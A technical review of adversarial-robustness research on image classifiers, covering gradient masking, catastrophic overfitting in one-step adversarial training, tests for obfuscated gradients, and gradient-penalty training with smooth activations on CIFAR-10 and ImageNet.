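Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no useful gradient because it copies the label of the closest training example. They argued that hiding the gradient does not remove the adversarial examples, and showed how to find them without it. The attacker sends inputs to the target model, records the labels it returns, and trains a substitute network on the labelled inputs. Images made by running FGSM on the substitute often fool the target too.

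Papernot and colleagues tried this on a network trained on FGSM examples. With a training radius of 0.15 and an attack radius of 0.3, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, FGSM on the network's own gradient succeeded on 10.12% of images, while images made on the substitute succeeded on 38.54%. With a training radius of 0.3, the same transferred attack succeeded on 1.31%. They concluded that training against small perturbations masks gradients and that training against larger ones gives real protection. The second claim relied on one-step attacks, which later work showed were too weak to support it.

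Their clearest case of small gradients was defensive distillation, which trains a network on softened class probabilities from another network. FGSM failed when applied directly to the distilled network but succeeded through a substitute network at every softening level they tried. They suggested that distillation shrinks the gradients near the training points without moving the adversarial examples.

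Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, separated networks that come to mask their gradients during training from defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They called the designed kind obfuscated gradients and found three sources of it, each with its own remedy:

- Some defences contain an operation with no derivative, or one that is numerically unstable. The attacker keeps the real operation when computing the output and replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
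- Some defences randomise the input or the network, so a gradient from one random draw is mostly noise. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation.
- Some defences pass the input through a long optimisation loop, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the input in terms of another variable so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

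Athalye and colleagues applied these remedies to nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. PGD training by Mądry and colleagues, one of the other two defences, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031.

### Why one-step training produces a curved loss

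Training can cause gradient masking without any unusual component in the network. FGSM training minimises the loss only at the corner of the ball that FGSM selects. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that two very different networks minimise this objective. One has a low loss everywhere in the ball, and the other has a low loss at the corner that its gradient selects and a high loss elsewhere.

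The weights determine both the loss and the gradient that selects the corner, so an update can reduce the objective without making the network more robust. It can change the signs of the gradient so that the attack moves to a corner where the loss is low, or it can curve the loss so that it rises from x and falls again before the corner.

A small example shows the bend. Let t be the fraction of the way from x to the FGSM corner, and suppose the margin along this path is

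m(t) = 2 − 16t(1 − t)

The margin is 2 at the image, −2 halfway to the corner and 2 again at the corner. With the logistic loss log(1 + e^−m), the loss is 0.127 at both ends and 2.13 in the middle. FGSM steps straight to the corner, where the loss is no higher than at the image, so the training step has almost nothing to correct. PGD with steps of a quarter of the radius stops in the middle, where the model misclassifies the image.

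A gradient penalty would discourage this bend, which FGSM training tolerates. The loss at t = 0 rises at a rate of 16 × 0.119 = 1.91, which is the gradient term ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖*, so the first-order estimate is 2.03, close to the true worst case. A gradient penalty thus prevents masking by large, misleading gradients but not masking by small ones, as in the single-kink example.

### Evidence from one-step training on ImageNet

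Tramèr and colleagues looked for the degenerate solution in an Inception v3 network that an earlier team had trained on ImageNet with Step-LL, a one-step attack, at radii up to 16/256. Step-LL is a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. On 1,000 random test images, the loss after one step averaged 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached for a network with standard training, and 7% for the one-step-trained network. (They describe the first figure as getting "within 19%" of the optimum, but the drop to 7% means the attack got worse only if the figure is the share of the optimum that the attack reaches.) The cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

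The masked network's gradient had an average norm of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the standard network, so the loss had not simply become flat near the data. Plots of the loss around individual images show that it bends sharply close to the image and that the gradient is a poor guide to the loss farther away.

If the loss bends only near the image, an attacker can move past the bend before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues moved each pixel by half the radius in a random direction, then used the other half for a single gradient step from the new point. The table shows the share of images each network misclassified at a radius of 16/256. Inception-ResNet v2 is a second, larger architecture.

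| Attack | Inception v3, standard | Inception v3, one-step training | Inception-ResNet v2, standard | Inception-ResNet v2, one-step training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

The ordinary one-step attack raised the error of the one-step-trained Inception v3 by less than five points, while the attack with the random step raised it by almost 43. The attack with the random step also beat an attack with two gradient steps on this network, so the gradient at the image was a worse guide than a random direction. On the other one-step-trained network, two gradient steps still worked better. The random step also strengthened the attack against standard networks, so some curvature in the loss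 near the data is normal and one-step training exaggerates it.

Transferred images gave further evidence that one-step training had weakened the attack more than it had strengthened the network. One-step images made on other networks, including undefended ones, fooled the one-step-trained Inception v3 between 35.2% and 36.3% of the time, compared with 26.6% for images made on its own gradient. Images made on the one-step-trained network were also weak against other networks. They raised the error of the standard Inception v3 to 36.4%, while images from a standard Inception v4 raised it to 43.8%.

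Tramèr and colleagues tried to remove the cause by generating some of the training images with attacks on other, fixed networks, whose gradients training cannot change. On Inception v3, this raised the one-step attack from 7% of the optimum to 13% or 18%, depending on the set of fixed networks. Error under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%, but the networks trained this way did no better than before against iterative attacks with full access.

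### Catastrophic overfitting

In one-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a usable gradient can become masked within a single epoch. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines it as overfitting to the weaker attack, not to the training images, and reports it for training with single-step DeepFool as well as FGSM.

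Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a ResNet-18 through FGSM training at 8/255. Until about epoch 23 the network was moderately robust, and its average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above its loss under FGSM. Then accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. FGSM accuracy can even exceed clean accuracy. Gomes trained a network with FGSM at 16/255 that classified 71.0% of clean test images correctly and 88.5% after an FGSM perturbation of that size, so the perturbation made the images easier for the network to classify.

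Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, saw a similar divergence in a wide residual network. FGSM and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts early in training, but by very different amounts later, once the loss surface had become sharply curved near the data.

### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the change with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby:

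E [ cos( ∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η) ) ], with η uniform in the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε

Alignment equals one if the loss is linear within the ball and is close to zero if the gradient turns nearly perpendicular. It collapsed in the same epoch as PGD accuracy. The same failure occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer, where one filter was enough to make the loss highly nonlinear near the data, so the failure does not require depth or excess capacity.

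Their analysis also changed the explanation of a popular remedy, starting FGSM from a random point in the ball. Wong and colleagues obtained 44.01% accuracy under 50-step PGD with this random start, compared with 0.00% when they started from the image itself. Lengthening the step from 8/255 to 10/255 raised accuracy to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 gave 0.00%. They suggested that the random start helps by exposing the network to a wider variety of perturbations.

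Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD perturbations to the corners of the cube during training, which removes the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. They argue that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. If the step has size α, with α at most 2ε, the expected ℓ2 length is at most

ε√d · √(1/3 + (α/ε)²/2 − (α/ε)³/6)

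With α = 1.25ε, the second factor is 0.89, so the perturbation is about 11% shorter than FGSM's. Under the quadratic model, this would make the second-order term 21% smaller for a given direction. With α = 2ε, the factor is one and the advantage disappears, which matches the failure at 16/255. A direct test supported this explanation. Plain FGSM training with early stopping, a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for a full step.

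Shorter steps only postpone the problem. Training with a random start worked up to a radius of 9/255 but gave 0% accuracy at 10/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore added a penalty, GradAlign, proportional to one minus the gradient alignment. FGSM training with this penalty was the only fast method in their comparison that avoided catastrophic overfitting at large radii, and it came close to ten-step PGD training.

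GradAlign constrains less than its success might suggest. It compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at a uniform random point, which is on average only about 58% as far from the image as the corner that FGSM reaches. Its cosine measure, like PertAlign, also ignores changes in the gradient's length. GradAlign takes extra computation too, because the training step needs the derivative of a gradient. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) halved the training time and outperformed GradAlign by aligning the scores at the two points instead of the gradients. They then dropped the alignment, kept only the added noise, and still avoided the collapse. Explicit alignment is therefore sufficient to prevent the collapse but probably not necessary.

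Other work suggests that collapses are more frequent than epoch-level plots show. *ZeroGrad* (2021) reports that accuracy measured batch by batch collapses even in training runs that end well. The random start apparently lets the network recover. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) uses this ability to recover, restoring robust accuracy with a few batches of ten-step PGD training whenever it drops past a threshold on validation images.

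### The shape of the distortion

To study the loss after the collapse, Teymourian and colleagues took a network that had overfitted at 8/255 and measured its accuracy under FGSM steps of many sizes, including negative steps, which move the image against the gradient. Accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 and −6/255 but stayed high at −2/255 and 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting. The network's loss is low around the clean image and around the point that the fixed training step reaches, but it misclassifies images in a region between them. Accuracy changes smoothly for small steps, so the surface is curved rather than jagged, and a quadratic model can describe it near the image.

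Their training method, SORA, uses this to choose the step size. Let p be the sign vector of the gradient g at the starting point, and g′ the gradient at the attacked image. SORA tracks

v = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁

which is the slope along the attack direction after the step, divided by the slope before it. A linear loss gives v = 1, and a step that has passed a peak gives a negative v. On the quadratic model, a step of size α gives v = 1 + α·pᵀHp/‖g‖₁, so the loss along p peaks at a distance of α/(1 − v). SORA uses this expression, with a fixed base step for α, a running average of v and an upper cap, as the largest step for the next batch. It then draws a separate step for each coordinate between zero and that limit.

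In the earlier example, the full FGSM jump gives v = −1 and correctly places the loss peak at half the jump. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA prevented catastrophic overfitting across datasets and architectures with one set of hyperparameters. Like PertAlign, SORA takes almost no extra computation.

### Small gradients without masking

A model can have small gradients, pass the tests for masking and still be easy to attack. Gomes trained CIFAR-10 networks with Jacobian regularisation, which penalises the squared size of J, the Jacobian of the scores in the chain rule for the loss gradient. The tables compare the strongest of these networks with three others. SPSA is a gradient-free attack that estimates a search direction from loss values at random nearby points. Unbounded PGD has no limit on the perturbation.

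| Accuracy at 8/255 | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack | Unbounded PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM training, after catastrophic overfitting | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD training | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 63.5% | 18.5% | 13.0% | 22.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

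| Measure | Mean gradient norm | Cosine of FGSM and PGD perturbations | Linearisation error, 8/255 | Linearisation error, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.068 | 0.06 | 3.85 | 30.2 |
| FGSM training, after catastrophic overfitting | 0.397 | 0.07 | 3.37 | 148.5 |
| PGD training | 0.020 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 0.025 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 2.44 |

The linearisation error is the error in the first-order estimate of the predicted class's score, relative to the true score. The Jacobian-regularised network is close to the PGD-trained one on every measure except linearisation error at 16/255. Its gradient is almost as small, FGSM and PGD perturb its inputs in similar directions, and Gomes did not class it as masked. But its accuracy under AutoAttack was 10.0%, compared with 27.5% for the PGD-trained network. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.5 points,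 which suggests about 200 test images, and a gap of 17.5 points is too large to be chance with that many images.

Hidden curvature does not explain the weakness, since FGSM alone cut the network's accuracy to 18.5%. The network's gradients may be small on average but large on the images that matter, or its margins may also be small. The longest perturbation allowed at 8/255 has length 1.74, so a gradient norm of 0.025 would raise the loss by at most about 0.04 to first order, far too little to explain the damage FGSM did. The reported norms probably include a scaling factor such as the batch size, so only their ratios are informative.

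### Signs of masking and what they miss

Athalye and colleagues listed five behaviours that suggest masking: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones, unbounded attacks fail on some images, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, and a larger radius does not increase the attack's success rate. They warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers came to treat the absence of these behaviours as proof that a defence does not mask its gradients.

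**A large gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy** shows that the gradient at the image is a poor guide to the rest of the ball. It is the best warning sign of catastrophic overfitting, where the gap in the first table is 73 points. The first item on Athalye and colleagues' list covers the opposite case, in which iterative attacks get stuck and do worse than a single step. That item gives no warning of catastrophic overfitting, because the iterative attack does far better after it.

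A gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy does not by itself identify a masking defence, because the standard network has a gap of 43 points. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations, which Gomes recommends as a measure of masking, has the same weakness, because it was 0.06 for the standard network and 0.07 for the overfitted one. The gap also misses defences that stop both attacks. Adversarial Interpolation, a published CIFAR-10 defence in the same tests, scored 76.0% under FGSM and 73.5% under PGD, but 39.0% under AutoAttack.

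**A gradient-free or transferred attack that beats a gradient attack is a sign of gradient masking.** An attacker with full access can always ignore the gradient, so a well-run attack with gradients should never do worse than one without. When it does, the gradient is hindering the attack. This sign exposed masking in the networks that Papernot and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues attacked, but it depends on a strong gradient-free attack. SPSA was weaker than PGD on the overfitted network and only half a point stronger on Adversarial Interpolation. Gomes clipped a network's weight updates during otherwise ordinary training. The network's accuracy was 11.5% under PGD, 41.0% under SPSA and 0.0% under AutoAttack, so comparing PGD with SPSA did not reveal that PGD was missing adversarial examples. Random sampling is weaker still, because it can easily miss a small region of adversarial examples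 in 3,072 dimensions.

**Accuracy that does not reach zero as the radius grows** is a sign that the attack is not optimising properly. With a radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can label them all correctly when their classes differ. Of the networks Gomes tested, only Adversarial Interpolation showed this sign, with 4.0% accuracy under unbounded PGD. An attack can reach 100% success without a limit and still fail at the radius that matters, because a very large perturbation may carry the image out of the region where the gradient is misleading.

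Tracking the loss as the radius grows is a more sensitive test. Vivek and Babu found that the average loss under FGSM rose steadily with the radius for a PGD-trained network but not for an FGSM-trained one. However, FGSM tests only one direction at each input, so a steady rise does not rule out higher loss in other directions.

Plotting the loss over a plane through the image, with one axis pointing towards an adversarial example, shows whether following the gradient would increase the loss. Zhang and colleagues did this for a defence that combines predictions from several noisy, rescaled copies of the image and from several layers of the network. The surface was full of spikes. Holding the random noise constant made it much smoother, so the noise caused most of the spikes.

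A smooth slice is weak evidence that gradients are usable, because it covers only two of 3,072 dimensions and its appearance depends on the axes and the scale. The masking that Teymourian and colleagues describe is also smooth, and a saturated loss can look flat.

### When the signs are absent

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, give a counterexample to the whole list. Parametric noise injection adds random noise of a learned size to a network's weights or activations, and its proposers had reported none of the five behaviours. On 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255, it raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 under ten-step PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 noise draws, accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise. Popovic and colleagues recommend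 adding such averaged attacks to the list, but note that these may still miss some cases.

AutoAttack can also miss nearby adversarial examples. It left the multi-resolution defence with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues then built an attack specifically for this defence. They made the adversarial images on a copy that combines its layers with a simple average, averaged the gradients over the random noise, changed the loss and took more steps. Accuracy fell to 11.3%, and to 10.9% when they combined this attack with a second one. The numbers come from 100 test images, with ten repetitions because the defence is random. The defence's designers had also pointed out that its gradients look like recognisable objects, as those of robust networks often do, but this did not guarantee robustness.

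Zhang and colleagues also tested the original evaluation. Their test replaces the network's last layer and retrains it so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack being evaluated. An adequate attack should succeed every time, but the original one succeeded on only 60% of inputs. Their own first attempt was instead too strong, because a bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the defence's bound. The lead designer of the defence found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now save the adversarial images to disk and check them against the original defence with a separate script.

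## Gradient penalties under strong attacks, and the role of smooth activations

Gomes trained a network with Jacobian regularisation that had small gradients and no sign of gradient masking, but it kept only 10% accuracy under AutoAttack. Results like this gave gradient penalties a reputation as a poor substitute for adversarial training. In 2024, however, a vision transformer trained with a gradient penalty and no attacked images came within five points of an adversarially trained one on ImageNet. The older experiments mostly used ReLU networks, and how well the penalty works depends heavily on the activation function.

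### Early results on CIFAR-10

Ross and Doshi-Velez proposed a penalty on the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient as a defence in 2018, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with the unsquared norm. Finlay and Oberman judged the evidence from this period mixed, since no penalty had matched multi-step adversarial training. They tried again with a version that avoids differentiating the gradient. It takes a short step of length h = 0.01 along a unit vector v and penalises the squared slope over that step:

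((ℓ(x + hv) − ℓ(x))/h)²

Against an ℓ2 attacker, v points along the gradient. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, it is the gradient's sign vector, scaled to length one.

To test the networks, they ran four attacks on 1,000 images and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each. The attacks were PGD, Carlini–Wagner, the gradient-free Boundary attack, and LogBarrier, which does not rely on the local gradient alone. PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, but another attack found a closer one for a significant share. The table lists accuracies on CIFAR-10, converted from their error rates.

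| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.1 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.1 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, weight 0.1 | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% | 5.2 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, weight 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.2 |

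The stronger penalty gave real robustness in less than half the training time. Finlay and Oberman report that adversarial training was ahead by about 5%, which fits the network trained at 2/255, but the network trained at 8/255 was 12.7 points ahead at that radius. They published before AutoAttack existed, so the true robust accuracy could be lower than reported.

The penalty may also have been too weak to show what the method can do. With the sign vector scaled to length one, the slope over the step is ‖g‖₁/√3072, so a weight of 1 on the squared slope is a weight of 1/3072 on the squared ℓ1 norm. For an image with an ℓ1 gradient norm of 20, the penalty is 0.13, while the first-order estimate of the rise in loss at 8/255 is 0.63. The high clean accuracy of the penalised networks is consistent with a mild penalty.

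The penalty also reduced the remainder. For a network trained with the squared ℓ2 penalty at a weight of 1, Finlay and Oberman estimated ω, the largest remainder in the attacker's favour, at 0.02 for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 0.05 for a radius of 1.0, almost the same as after adversarial training at 8/255. With a weight of 0.1, ω rose from 0.08 at a radius of 0.5 to 0.50 at a radius of 1.0, where it was 86% of the gradient term. A strong penalty can therefore flatten the loss well beyond the data point, whereas a weak one may flatten it only close to the point. The finite step contributes a little to the flattening, because it also penalises any bend within a distance of 0.01.

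Their ImageNet results were much weaker. Under ℓ∞ attacks, a ResNet-50 trained with the squared ℓ2 penalty had a top-five accuracy of 47.2% at 2/255 and 4.1% at 8/255, compared with 9.8% and 1.1% for the undefended network. The penalty was designed for ℓ2 attacks rather than ℓ∞ attacks.

Ma and colleagues used the unsquared ℓ1 penalty as a baseline for their second-order method, calling it FOAR (first-order adversarial regulariser). They trained a ten-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and computed the gradient at one of three points: the clean image, a random point nearby, or an image already perturbed by one step of PGD. Only the clean-image version is strictly a gradient penalty. The last column of the table uses adversarial images generated against a separate, undefended network.

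| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty at the clean image | 74.43% | 33.39% | 23.65% | 68.58% |
| Penalty at a random point | 73.96% | 33.62% | 24.71% | 69.04% |
| Penalty after one PGD step | 65.84% | 36.96% | 32.28% | 63.56% |
| Adversarial training | 80.64% | 50.96% | 42.86% | 77.19% |

(The paper heads the last column differently for the three penalised networks, but the value for the third matches the transfer accuracy it prints elsewhere.)

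Penalizing the gradient at the clean image gave only about half as much robustness to a multi-step attack as adversarial training did. Nothing suggests gradient masking, because PGD on the network's own gradient was far more effective than transferred adversarial images. The first-order penalty therefore didn't push this network into the saturated state that the second-order penalty produced.

Ma and colleagues also tested the best of the three, which uses a PGD step, against each of AutoAttack's four components. The strongest component reduced its accuracy to 27.56% at 8/255, compared with 38.99% for adversarial training. They concluded that a first-order approximation alone is not sufficient. Their experiments don't establish how much of the shortfall comes from the missing higher-order terms and how much from the difficulty of training a small ReLU network with such a penalty.

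### A vision transformer on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the plain ℓ1 penalty on clean images with a much larger model, the Swin-B transformer, which uses a smooth activation function. Their training loss is

0.8·ℓ(x) + 1.2·(ε/σ)‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

where ε/σ is the radius of 4/255 on the scale of the rescaled pixels. Dividing by 0.8 shows that the penalty is 1.5 times the first-order estimate of the rise in loss, which is the estimate for an attacker with a radius of 6/255. They started from a network with standard training and trained it for 100 epochs. The rival started from the same kind of checkpoint and followed the strongest adversarial training recipe they knew of for ImageNet, with a three-step PGD attack at 4/255.

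| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalised network reached 92% of the comparison network's robust accuracy at 4/255 without training on attacked images. Its training took 1.85 seconds per batch, compared with 2.94 for the other network. Raising the penalty's weight to 1.4 and lowering the ordinary loss's weight to 0.6 increased AutoAttack accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

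A small average gradient is not enough to make these figures credible. On a standard ResNet-50, ten steps of PGD failed on only 0.25% of ImageNet images, where the average ℓ1 gradient norm was 0.030, compared with 3,021 on the rest. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 0.00%, so the small gradients were probably caused by saturation.

The penalised transformer passed the usual tests for gradient masking. Its accuracy was 54% under 100-step PGD using its own gradient, and 63.59% on adversarial images transferred from the adversarially trained model. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised the success rate by 0.02%, and adding two more attacks raised it by 0.08%. Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the radius grew. Such tests can miss masking, but this network has no random noise or other component that would obstruct a gradient attack. The ImageNet results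 come from one group's training runs, and independent runs would be a useful check.

One-step adversarial training, using FGSM with a random start, did worse on the same architecture and collapsed at epoch 43. By epoch 57 the network had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. The penalised network trained for all 100 epochs without collapsing, and it was already 0.8 points more robust than the FGSM-trained network just before that network collapsed.

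Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network at 8/255. The penalty gave 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.74% on clean images, compared with 42.05% and 69.81% for adversarial training. But their adversarially trained network was a weak baseline. Other researchers have trained 18-layer residual networks against ten-step PGD and reached over 80% clean accuracy, with about 50% under a comparable PGD attack, compared with 48.85% for this baseline. The 2.45-point gap under AutoAttack therefore probably understates the penalty's disadvantage.

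They also tried a penalty on the direction of the gradient instead of its size. The penalty falls as the input gradient of a class's score becomes more similar, by cosine similarity, to a map of the image's edges. Because cosine similarity ignores length, shrinking the gradients does not reduce the penalty. This gave 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 76.80% on clean images. Some variants failed. When the penalty used the absolute value of the gradient, the gradient matched the edges in magnitude, but its signs flipped rapidly between neighbouring pixels and the network gained no robustness.

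### Whether the widening gap comes from curvature

Adversarial training's lead over the penalty grows from 0.42 points at a radius of 1/255 to 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255, a factor of 2.8 for the first doubling and 3.8 for the second. We would expect this pattern if the penalised network had more curvature, since the second-order term quadruples each time the radius doubles. At larger radii, under PGD with 100 steps, the lead continues to grow but stays below ten points up to 32/255.

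The accuracies alone don't support this conclusion, because the penalised network starts 0.58 points ahead on clean images. A fairer comparison is how much accuracy each network loses under attack.

| Accuracy lost from clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 5.74 | 11.58 | 26.20 |
| Adversarial training | 4.74 | 9.82 | 21.08 |
| Ratio | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.24 |

The penalised network loses about a fifth more at every radius. A network with the same curvature as the other network but slightly steeper gradients or slightly smaller margins could produce the same pattern.

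A second problem is the radius used to train the adversarially trained network that serves as the comparison. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained theirs at 4/255, which prepares it for attacks of that size, and they acknowledge that the gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 might have been larger if they had used a smaller radius. Finlay and Oberman's results show how much this choice matters. Under attacks at 2/255, their stronger penalty beat a network trained at 8/255 by 4.4 points but lost to one trained at 2/255 by 1.7 points. Under attacks at 8/255, it lost to these networks by 12.7 and 4.8 points, respectively. Much of the apparent growth in the gap as attacks get stronger can therefore come from comparing the penalty with a network trained at the larger radius.

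The gap does not always widen as perturbations grow. Against the strongest component of AutoAttack, the FOAR network with a PGD step trailed adversarial training by 13.2 points at 4/255, 12.7 at 6/255 and 11.4 at 8/255. Most of that gap was already present on clean images.

Measuring the loss directly gives a clearer answer. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues computed its gradients and Hessians for 3,200 ImageNet images. The table gives the averages at the clean images.

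| Training | ℓ2 norm of the gradient | Spectral norm of the Hessian | Normalised curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.7 | about 10⁶ | about 10⁴ |
| Gradient penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 | 2.15 |
| Adversarial training | 0.31 | 0.75 | 2.17 |

At the data point, the penalty lowered curvature as much as adversarial training did, although it contains no curvature term. Part of this reduction is automatic, since a 93-fold drop in the gradient would by itself cut the softmax part of the Hessian roughly 8,600-fold. The measured drop is more than a hundred times larger than that. A few extreme images may dominate the standard network's average, but the curvature of the scores probably fell too.

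The two robust networks differ away from the data point. For 1,000 images, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues followed the straight line from the clean image to a version attacked with five steps of PGD. The networks had similar gradient norms and curvatures at the start of the line. A short way along it, the normalised curvature of the penalised network rose sharply above that of the adversarially trained network, and its gradient norm also became higher. The penalised network's loss was lower very close to the image but higher further out.

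We would expect this behaviour from a penalty that constrains only the gradient at the data point, and it is better evidence of higher-order terms than the widening gap. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network may overfit to the clean images, which would make its derivatives there look better than those nearby. The measurement is limited because the five-step attack is weak and the curvature estimates along the line use only two steps of the iterative method that finds the largest eigenvalue.

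A test with random perturbations showed a smaller difference in the same direction. It takes two random points in the ℓ∞ ball, compares the loss at a point between them with the value predicted by linear interpolation, and squares the error. The average over 10,000 images was 0.0036 after standard training, 0.000019 with the penalty and 0.000008 after adversarial training. Both robust networks are close to linear in random directions, so the penalised network's excess curvature is probably mostly in the directions an attack would take.

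Experiments that move the penalty away from the clean image support the same conclusion. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs with the gradient taken at images with Gaussian noise, AutoAttack accuracy rose only from 51.66% to 52.04%. With the gradient taken at adversarial images, accuracy reached 56.49%, slightly above the 56.12% of adversarial training. However, they obtained this second network by fine-tuning the adversarially trained one for a single epoch, so most of its robustness came from the earlier training.

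### Why the penalty fails on ReLU networks

The transformer's success raises the question of why similar penalties had done so badly before. To isolate the effect of the activation function, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLU units in a ResNet-50 with standard training with one of two smooth alternatives, GELU or SiLU. GELU multiplies its input u by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than u, and SiLU multiplies u by the logistic function of u. Both resemble ReLU with a rounded corner. The replacement reduced accuracy to zero, so they fine-tuned all the networks, including the ReLU one, for three epochs before training each for 50 epochs with the penalty or with three-step PGD. The penalty and the loss had equal weights in this experiment.

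| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy under the penalty and one point under adversarial training.

Training with a gradient penalty could fail on a ReLU network in two ways. It might be unable to lower the penalty without ruining the network's accuracy, or it might lower the penalty easily without making the network robust, because the loss rises beyond the next kink, as in the single-kink example. The second failure would leave good clean accuracy and low robust accuracy, so the ReLU network's clean accuracy of 16.94% suggests the first. Its clean accuracy fell sharply during training and its robust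 accuracy barely rose, whereas the GELU network converged much as it did under adversarial training.

The cause is probably the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights. Consider one unit, max(0, x − t), with an adjustable threshold t and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The slope with respect to x is 1 for inputs above t and 0 for inputs below it, so the average slope is 1 − t, which falls as t rises. But for any single input other than t, a tiny change in t leaves the slope unchanged, so backpropagation gives a derivative of zero. The penalty's gradient therefore doesn't move the threshold, even though raising it would reduce the penalty. It can only shrink the weights that set the slopes, which also damages the network's predictions.

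A smooth activation restores the missing derivative. If the slope rises gradually from 0 to 1 around t, its derivative with respect to t is minus the activation's second derivative at x − t. This is nonzero for inputs near t, and its average over all inputs is −1, the correct value, as long as t is not too close to 0 or 1. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain more briefly that the penalty depends on gradients that are not differentiable in a ReLU network, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to work.

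The same example may explain how Finlay and Oberman trained ReLU networks successfully. They estimate the slope by comparing the unit's output at x and x + h. For inputs less than h below the threshold t, the unit switches on during the step, and the derivative of the estimated slope with respect to t is −1/h. These inputs make up a fraction h of the total, so the average derivative is again −1. Finite differences therefore let training account for kinks that exact differentiation misses. Finlay and Oberman also used a weaker penalty, which could explain their success too. Neither study varied both factors, so the evidence cannot separate the two explanations.

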